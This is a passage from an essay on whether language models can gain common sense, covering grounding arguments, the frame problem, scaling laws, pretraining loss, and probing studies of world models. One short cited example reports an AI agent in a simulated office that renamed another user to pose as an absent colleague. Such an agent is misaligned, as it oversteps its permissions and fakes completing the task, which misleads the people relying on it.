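3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a model that learns only from text cannot learn what words mean.

In 2022, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a system trained only on language would always fall far short of human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle". A language model can use the word, but understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation. In a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing, 51 per cent agreed that a text-only model with enough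 data and computing power could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

The third step is the weak one. A word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other words, and text is full of these relations. McCarthy could reason about who had climbed Mount Everest even though he had never been there. The octopus also had very little text to learn from, since it had overheard only two people. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bears is better placed to advise the islander, even without direct experience of bears.

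Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the dispute mixes up different dimensions of meaning. One kind of representation consists in the inferences a word supports, and another in tracking something in the environment. The octopus plainly lacks the tracking kind but may still have the inferential kind. Nunes and Antunes add that tracking doesn't require having the experience oneself. A robot will never be hungry as a person is, but it can connect the word "hungry" to the world if its job is to feed people. But they do not accept that imitating patterns of use is enough, because someone who learns to bark so that a dog behaves has not mastered dog speech.

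For McCarthy's purposes, acting effectively matters more than feeling sensations such as being tickled. The concern is that a model may rely on correlations between words that happen to hold in familiar cases. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an example. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the answer, and when researchers altered the test so that these clues no longer worked, BERT did no better than chance. Shortcuts like this fail when the situation changes, so open situations are the place to look for them. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* later reported that Melanie Mitchell regards doing the right thing in a new situation as the core of understanding, a point McCarthy might have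 put in much the same way.

### Things that persist

Gary Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis around the end of 2024, begins from McCarthy's early work on common sense. The two have worked on the problem for years. In one project they built a logical model of reasoning about containers when some of the facts are missing, and found that it needed to represent objects, time, geometry, actions and the history of each object. Their case against language models comes down to this:

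1. Common sense reasoning is about entities that have properties, interact in space and persist in time.
2. A language model learns how words relate to one another, and nothing in its training makes it represent entities.
3. So nobody can rely on it for common sense reasoning.

They don't think adding pictures helps much. They describe the output of OpenAI's video generator Sora as a stream of images that, unlike the world of a video game, is not divided into objects with properties. They also don't think a video game's physics engine would be enough, because simulation needs accurate information about shapes and positions, which people usually lack. In their most striking example, researchers placed an agent in a simulated office, where it had to ask a colleague some questions. When it couldn't find that person on the internal chat system, it changed another user's name to the colleague's,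 though a person would know that renaming somebody doesn't turn them into somebody else.

The second premise is open to objection because it infers what a model does from how developers train it. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that next-token prediction profoundly shapes a model's output, but points out that nobody knows whether the model does anything else internally. Suppose a woman in a story puts her keys in a drawer, goes out, and comes back to fetch them. A model that keeps a record of where the keys are will predict the ending better than one that doesn't, so training may well favour such a record. Researchers have since looked inside models for records of this kind.

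The remaining objection is that language models are unreliable. Marcus and Davis admit that newer models no longer made the mistakes they had collected from GPT-3 in 2020, and even that such models might have some form of knowledge. They object that whenever developers fix one example, others turn up. This is a fair complaint, but it is about how often models go wrong, and we cannot judge how often later models do from the errors of 2024.

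### No goals and no lasting lessons

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, pressed a different objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It would apply even if a model knew everything that people have ever written:

1. In a situation that nobody foresaw, a system has to act, see what happens and learn from it.
2. This kind of learning requires a goal, so that some results count as better than others.
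3. A language model learns to match what people have written, which is not a goal in the world, and its weights stay fixed while it works.
4. So it cannot learn from its situation.

Rapaport similarly writes that language models only react. He says they have no initiative, carry out no plans of their own and cannot learn new things after training. He presents these gaps as goals for research rather than permanent limits, and warns that the list may already be out of date.

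Reinforcement learning rewards success, which gives training a goal other than matching text. An agent can also try something, read the error message, try something else and keep notes. These steps don't change its weights, and the agent loses what it has learned unless it reads the notes again, so Sutton is right that something is missing. How much this matters depends on the task. McCarthy's shopper could check on her son's plane by seeing that something she already knew was relevant, without learning anything lasting. Fixed weights look like a more serious handicap for an agent that has to master a new job over a year.

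McCarthy asked only that a system use the available information to achieve its goals, not that it invent them. It must still invent smaller goals along the way, such as finding out whether the plane is late. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) raises this point about agents in open-ended settings, where nobody has determined what they should try to predict, so they must choose which hypotheses and subgoals are worth pursuing. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks. Its goals still depend on how developers built and instructed it, even when the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". But outside influences shape everyone's goals, so this hardly separates agents from people.

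### Do language models face the frame problem?

The frame problem, in its narrow sense, was a problem for people writing axioms. A language model contains no axioms, so the problem does not arise in that form.

A language model must still be right about what an action leaves unchanged, and sometimes it is not. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method in which a language model works out the state of the world after each action in turn. It connects the types of error that remained with the frame, ramification and qualification problems, and concludes that all three are still difficult for language models. However, DeepSeek-V3 did consistently well on all three sets of test questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini sometimes did worse with the method than with ordinary prompting. This looks more like a rate of mistakes that varies between models than a limit in principle.

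Nunes and Antunes also see a trace of the narrow problem in how language models compute. A sensible logical program leaves alone whatever an action has not affected, a strategy McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. A language model, by contrast, calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it predicts one. This is wasteful, but the amount of computation per token doesn't grow with the number of facts in the world, so it has little to do with McCarthy's concern.

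The broad frame problem, how to tell what is relevant, remains. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Bar-Hillel had assumed that a machine would need to sort all its facts afresh for each problem. A language model instead learns in training how much weight to give each part of the text when predicting the next token, and what it has learned about bears or airports affects the prediction without any search through a list. This answers Bar-Hillel's question of how a machine could do it at all, but it does not guarantee that the model will weigh the right things. Fodor's problem also applies literally to a reasoning model, which at some point has to stop writing intermediate steps and answer.

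Oka tried to test the broad problem directly. Each model played a city guide whose visitor wants to go to the library, and the prompt listed ten facts, including mimosa in bloom, free ice cream at a shopping mall and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model had to explain which facts affected the route, then revise its plan when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to go on to a museum. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60 and GPT-4o 47.0, while nine small open models scored between 0 and 28. Oka takes this as a sign that some models may be acquiring the ability. But she had already chosen the ten facts. Telling which of them matter takes some common sense, but the hard part of the broad problem is to think of the collapsing building when nobody has mentioned it. So the designers of a language model don't have to solve the frame problem for it, but the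 model still has to deal with the problem in its tasks, as Lord Kelvin did.

### How much do the critics claim?

The most modest claim, which Browning and LeCun made in 2022, is that models trained only on text will fall short of human-level intelligence. Reporting bias and the octopus thought experiment support this claim but no stronger one, because a camera can record what people leave out of text and show what words refer to. Developers now train many models on images as well, so the claim could be true and still matter little to the systems people use.

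Some critics make the stronger claim that systems built on language models will also fall short, even with images, tools and reinforcement learning. They include Sutton, as well as Marcus and Davis, who expected agents to work badly until there was major progress on common sense, which might require a wholesale revision of AI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) argues that gradually improving language models is not a practical route to human-level AI with the computing power anyone can realistically obtain, though the models could be significant parts of a human-level system. Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, also expects scaling to level off before it produces autonomous systems, and cites LeCun's remark that AI still lacks the common sense of a cat. Rapaport and Mitchell make a weaker claim. They deny that the language models they discuss understand the world as people do,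 but neither rules out that AI may do so. The arguments about persisting things and fixed weights apply to whole systems, but each concerns a missing part that developers can try to add. After enough additions, it becomes hard to say whether the result is still a system built on a language model.

The strongest claim is that a system that learns only from data will fail, whatever the data. Sutton rejects this because he wants machines to learn everything from their own experience, and he objects that language models learn from the wrong source. Marcus and Davis come close to accepting the claim. They call it unrealistic to hope that reliable common sense will emerge from large collections of text and video, and they want researchers to work directly on reasoning about entities.

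Some critics extend the objection to every computer program. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that more knowledge or computing capacity would not enable a robot to respond to all situations, because there is no "frame of all frames". Rapaport discusses two later versions. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no currently known mathematical technique can reproduce human intelligence. The computer scientist Peter Denning points out that there are more mathematical functions than possible programs, and infers that there are not enough language models to cover all the functions in human interaction. This does not follow, because people may never use any of the functions that lack a program. Everything people will ever say to each other is finite, and a program exists for any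 finite set of inputs and outputs. Rapaport replies to both arguments that, without a proof that some essential part of thinking is non-computable, whether machines can think is an empirical question.

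## Why do others expect larger language models to acquire common sense?

Supporters and critics of scaling both start from the fact that a language model learns by predicting text. Supporters hold that a network can predict text very well only by learning much of what people know, and that developers know how to keep improving its predictions. The second claim has far more evidence behind it than the first, and that evidence concerns the loss, a measure of prediction error.

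### The loss and its floor

The loss is the average penalty that a model pays for the tokens in a text:

`L = −(1/T) × Σ ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)`

The text has *T* tokens, and *q* is the probability that the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is measured in nats. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At a loss of 1 nat, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent.

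No model can bring the loss down to zero, because people are not wholly predictable. Suppose that novelists often write "the ball landed on" and then a number from a roulette wheel, with all 37 numbers equally common. The best possible predictor gives each number a probability of 1/37 and pays ln 37, or 3.61 nats. A worse model spends half its probability on other continuations, such as "the floor". It gives each number only 1/74 and pays 4.30 nats. The extra 0.69 is the part that better training could remove. In general:

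`L = H + D, where H = −Σ p ln p and D = Σ p ln(p/q)`

Here *p* is the true probability of each continuation and *q* is the model's. *H* is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. *D* is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds *H*, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing precisely, so nobody can tell from the loss alone how much a model could still improve.

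### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper from OpenAI for which they had trained many small and medium-sized models. They found that the loss followed simple formulas, some of which held over a ten-million-fold range:

`L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076`

`L(D) = (3.7 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095`

`L(C) = (3.3 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050`

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is now the number of training tokens, and *C* is the computation used in training, in units of about 10²⁰ operations. Each formula assumes that the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The constants depend on the text and the choice of tokens, so the exponents matter more. An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and that halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The return is very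 poor but predictable, so a company could use the formula to decide whether a larger model was worth the money.

These formulas would let the loss fall to zero, which the entropy of text rules out. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave it a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

`L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28`

The 1.69 is their estimate of the entropy of the training text. The second term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

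Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the 2020 paper's advice to spend most of any extra computation on a larger network. They found that the network and the data should grow at about the same rate. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With roughly the same computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

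Developers have since changed their data and methods so much that neither set of constants applies to current models. The lasting result was that the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. But this doesn't establish what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### From prediction to understanding

In interviews in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that a model has to understand the events in a text to predict its next token well. His example was a detective novel in which the detective, on the last page, gathers everyone in a room and announces the name of the murderer. The next token is that name. A model can infer from grammar that a name is coming, and from the earlier chapters which names are possible. With eight suspects, a model that knows only this much has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, on that token. A model that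 has followed the alibis and motives and is 90 per cent sure of the culprit has a loss of 0.11 nats.

The example suits McCarthy's problem because the author has hidden the clues among hundreds of details without marking the ones that matter. It is still easier than real life, because a fair novelist puts everything the reader needs on the page, and nobody had arranged the facts that way for McCarthy's woman at the butcher's counter.

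*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, addresses the objection that a network will find some easier way to predict text. Gwern accepts that neural networks learn superficial patterns and memorized answers first. For example, a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would occupy, so memorizing works better on a small body of text. But there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000 and a trillion pairs below a million. As the text grows, a network that memorizes sums must either store more of them or give wrong answers, and eventually the general procedure takes the least space for accurate prediction. Gwern expects the same pressure to favour general rules on every subject that people write about.

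In its broader form, the scaling hypothesis holds that intelligence comes from simple units and a simple learning method, applied to varied enough experience at a large enough scale. Gwern's main evidence was that GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2, had stayed on the predicted loss curve and had also gained an ability nobody had trained it for. It could carry on with a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. McCarthy had wanted the Advice Taker to change its behaviour when somebody told it something, and GPT-3 did this in a crude way without using formal logic. Gwern also judged by eye from the graphs that a network with about ten trillion weights would master WinoGrande, a test of the common sense needed to work out what a pronoun refers to.

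Richard Sutton had made a related argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook them. In chess, the winning method was massive search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. On this view, Cyc was the wrong kind of project because it relied on facts written by hand over decades. However, Sutton generalizes from a handful of cases, and the most famous, chess and Go, are bounded problems with rules fixed in advance. He also doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson, because they depend heavily on knowledge that people have written down.

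The case can also be made in terms of compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that anyone who has the model can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Shrinking a file requires finding regularities in it, and many regularities in text come from the world that the text describes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the various techniques for building AI systems mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

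All these arguments are convincing about a model with no excess loss. Such a model would write what people write in every situation that people write about, and it could hardly do that without common sense. But no model will reach that limit, and the arguments don't establish how much common sense a model has when it is merely close.

### One token in ten thousand

Suppose that common sense decides one token in 10,000. At each of these places, a model without common sense gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent, and a model with it gives 99 per cent. The proportion is invented, but the arithmetic is instructive:

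`ln 0.99 − ln 0.50 = 0.683`

`0.683 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00007`

The model now gives the right answer a probability of nearly one, up from one half, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00007 nats per token. By the 2020 formula, a model with a loss of 2 could get the same reduction by using 0.07 per cent more computation, so the improvement would be too small to notice in the loss.

The example also suggests why models might acquire common sense late. Training improves a model fastest where it can reduce the loss most, which means on grammar, stock phrases and often-repeated facts. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent on the common sense tokens would lower the loss by only another 0.0000009, so the pressure to remove the last errors is even weaker.

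But a small average gain can be large in total. A trillion tokens of training text would contain 100 million tokens that depend on common sense. Saving 0.683 nats on each, or almost one bit, would shrink the compressed text by about 12 megabytes. A compressor could use several megabytes to store common sense and still reduce the total size. The example therefore gives reason to think that the loss is a poor way to detect common sense, but no reason to think that a model can't learn it from text.

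Small gains in accuracy per token can also produce sudden gains on long tasks when only the finished task is tested. In 2021 a commenter called janus gave the example of a 100-token task that fails if any token is wrong. A model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent of the time.

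The comment appeared under *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021), a sceptical post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who replied that ordinary writing is also a long task, but its quality improves smoothly as models grow. Most odd word choices do not ruin a text. The leap therefore appears only in tasks where a single mistake can cause failure, and only while a model's accuracy passes through the critical range. Planning a trip could well be such a task, since one overlooked condition can spoil it.

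### Reasons to expect less

In the same discussion, nostalgebraist suggested how the loss could keep falling without much growth in understanding. On this account, a model learns some real rules early, such as English syntax, and then uses them to store a huge amount of text in compressed form. Its answer to a question is a kind of average over the stored passages that resemble it. Compressing text does not require understanding it, since an ordinary file-compression program can compress a mathematics book.

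The evidence was an experiment janus had reported. GPT-3 sorted a list of five whole numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 per cent when it gave ten examples, and 76 per cent when it imitated the documentation of a programming language. The last prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. The wording should make little difference to a program with a sorting procedure, so nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-3 was drawing on memories of programming tutorials. This is good evidence about GPT-3 but weaker evidence about its successors, since Gwern's argument implies that memorizing will dominate until the network and the data are large enough. nostalgebraist agreed that models would eventually have to learn the real rules or stop improving. The disagreement was about how long models would keep benefiting from memorizing, and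 the small rewards in the example above suggest that it could be a long time.

Developers might run out of text by then. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock of human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. With 300 trillion training tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss 0.036 nats above the floor even for an infinitely large network. This extrapolates far beyond the data the formula was fitted to, but 0.036 nats is more than 500 times the gain from common sense in the example, so a model could train on all the available text and still lack common sense.

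Better text can make up for some of the shortage. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Improvements in the text helped as much as a twelvefold increase in computation would have, and improvements in the recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They tested the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear that the ratio holds for the largest models.

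Sutskever had become more cautious by then. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, with bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform what AI could do. His larger worry was that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. A person who did as well as these models on difficult tests would not normally make such mistakes.

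### The loss since 2022

AI companies seldom publish the loss of their best models. Pachocki did so in November 2026, when he proposed that companies use loss as a common measure in safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) but have not yet had reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

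overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The typical probability that the base model gave to the right token therefore rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

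Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The old scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by less than the one before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Sutskever's remarks were therefore a fair description of OpenAI's pretraining up to the end of 2025, though they would have been wrong within months as a forecast of stagnation.

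The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the acceleration was an artefact of measurement, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI measured the loss on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little support for this in 19 models whose weights anyone can download. He computed their losses separately on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three losses were closely correlated.

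gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures are some help here. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published them in December. He had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. By the figures in the Chinese report, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 to 0.279 in the 23 months to February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 in the seven months to November 2026. That is about two and a half times as fast. Anthropic used different text, so the losses themselves are not comparable with OpenAI's, but the smaller acceleration suggests that catching up explains part of OpenAI's and not all of it.

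Size explains less of the progress than the word "scaling" implies. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. The hope that the loss would keep falling has therefore held up well, better than the belief that larger networks and more text would be enough to lower it.

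The loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. The Chinese report sets the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 score far higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss, and o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated this effect for his 19 models and found that, at a fixed loss, their scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 per cent of the yearly rise among the best downloadable models, with a margin of error from 35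 to 75 per cent. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models.

Even where the loss tracks ability, it has been a poor guide to which abilities come next. overfeed.news cites OpenAI as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Common sense would be especially hard to place on that scale, because its gain in the worked example is about a thirtieth of the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, which already looks like no change.

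OpenAI's choice of text adds to the difficulty, because a company's code contains very little about butchers, janitors or what a traveller forgot to pack. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a test covering 546 kinds of writing and code, because researchers had been assuming that a model's loss on one kind would carry over to others. Ivanov's results suggest that it usually does, at least roughly, so OpenAI's models have probably improved at predicting ordinary prose as well.

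## Do language models form a model of the world from text?

The loss doesn't show whether a language model tracks things, such as the keys in the drawer, or only words. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks for a world model, an internal representation of objects, states and causes that a system uses to predict or plan.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to read a particular fact from these numbers. Without changing the language model, they run it on many inputs for which they know the fact, record the activations, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the others.

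If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activations. But some of it would be there even in an untrained network, because activations depend on the input, so researchers also probe a network with random weights for comparison. The model may also not use the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information, which a probe alone cannot do. Researchers alter the activations partway through the calculation and check whether the model's output changes as they predicted. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

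### The Othello network

The best-known intervention of this kind involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. Discs can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, with no rules and no picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Another network was trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of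 all possible games. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, which memorizing games cannot explain.

The researchers then trained a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. At best it misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent when trained on the activations of an untrained network. They intervened by changing the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, which also changed the set of legal moves. Over 1,000 cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged by the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce.

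A simpler, linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had failed on at least a fifth of the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network records each occupied square as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore fail even when the network contains the information, because the researcher has looked for it in the wrong form.

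Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. It must therefore have another way to find legal moves late in the game that doesn't depend on the complete board, perhaps a simple one, since by then most empty squares are legal moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

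These results show that a network trained only to predict the next token can represent what the tokens describe. But the Othello networks learned the game from lists of moves, which are much tidier than ordinary text.

### Places, dates and colours

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama 2, a family of Meta language models trained on ordinary text, represents where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict dates. The table shows their results as *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

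| What the probe predicted | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

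The larger model did better throughout, and the biggest relative gain was for New York, where many of the places are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that these scores could be misleading. If a model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn the position of each country's centre and put both Lyon and Marseille in the middle of France. It would score well, but the map would be in the probe, not the model. They therefore trained probes without any places from a given country and tested them on that country. The error for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position. The researchers considered this weak evidence for a map inside the model.

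Interventions gave better evidence for dates. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity tracked release dates. They held it at different values while the model completed a sentence about when somebody wrote a famous work, and the predicted decade changed. Switching off a neuron that tracked location made the model worse at predicting, for instance, the word "Europe" in a statement that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes there. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since used a more flexible probe on the same data and again found structured representations of time and space in the smallest Llama 2.

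An older study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), shows how much of this structure may already lie in the text. It compared colour words in three early language models with a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. A linear map from the activations of one of the models, BERT, to this space explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than the same map did with the colours shuffled. Simple counts of the words that occur next to each colour word reached 72 points on the same measure. The language models beat the counts more clearly on another measure, which compared similarities between pairs of colours, but even there a simple model of word meanings nearly matched BERT.

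Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-only model could connect such a structure to something outside it. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they drew small grids out of text characters and showed GPT-3 examples of a few directions. The model could then use related directions that the examples had left out. It could also give numerical codes for colours after seeing the codes for others. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a text-only model may already have enough conceptual structure to need only a few examples. This partly answers the octopus argument, though a grid of characters is still text.

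### The streets of Manhattan

A network can appear to have a world model without having one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. The program would seem to have almost mastered the game if it were judged by its share of legal moves, the measure researchers had used for Othello.

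Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence that it rules out after the other. The team applied these tests to networks trained on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides. The map contained 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and for each route the networks received only the two endpoints and a list of compass directions.

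One network, trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, found a valid route between new pairs of points 99 per cent of the time and the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91 per cent of cases. But the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same state.

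This mattered when the researchers forced detours on the networks by replacing some of their chosen turns with other legal turns at random. They compared the first network with another that had learned from random walks through the city:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
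| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks was much more robust, but it passed the same-state test only half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

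The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the new tests, while the one trained on human championship games did badly. This is a problem for text-only models. People mostly write about sensible actions, so their writing, like championship games and shortest routes, contains little about what happens after a senseless one.

Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 on the same-state test. This was because, when two lists of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one list but not after the other.

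### Orbits without Newton

The next experiment returned to McCarthy's usual example of a bounded theory, celestial mechanics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

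`F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²`

They trained the network a little further to predict this force, gave it some correct values, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas then found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was `F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))`, which doesn't include distance. A simple program that received the true masses, distances and velocities produced the right law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient.

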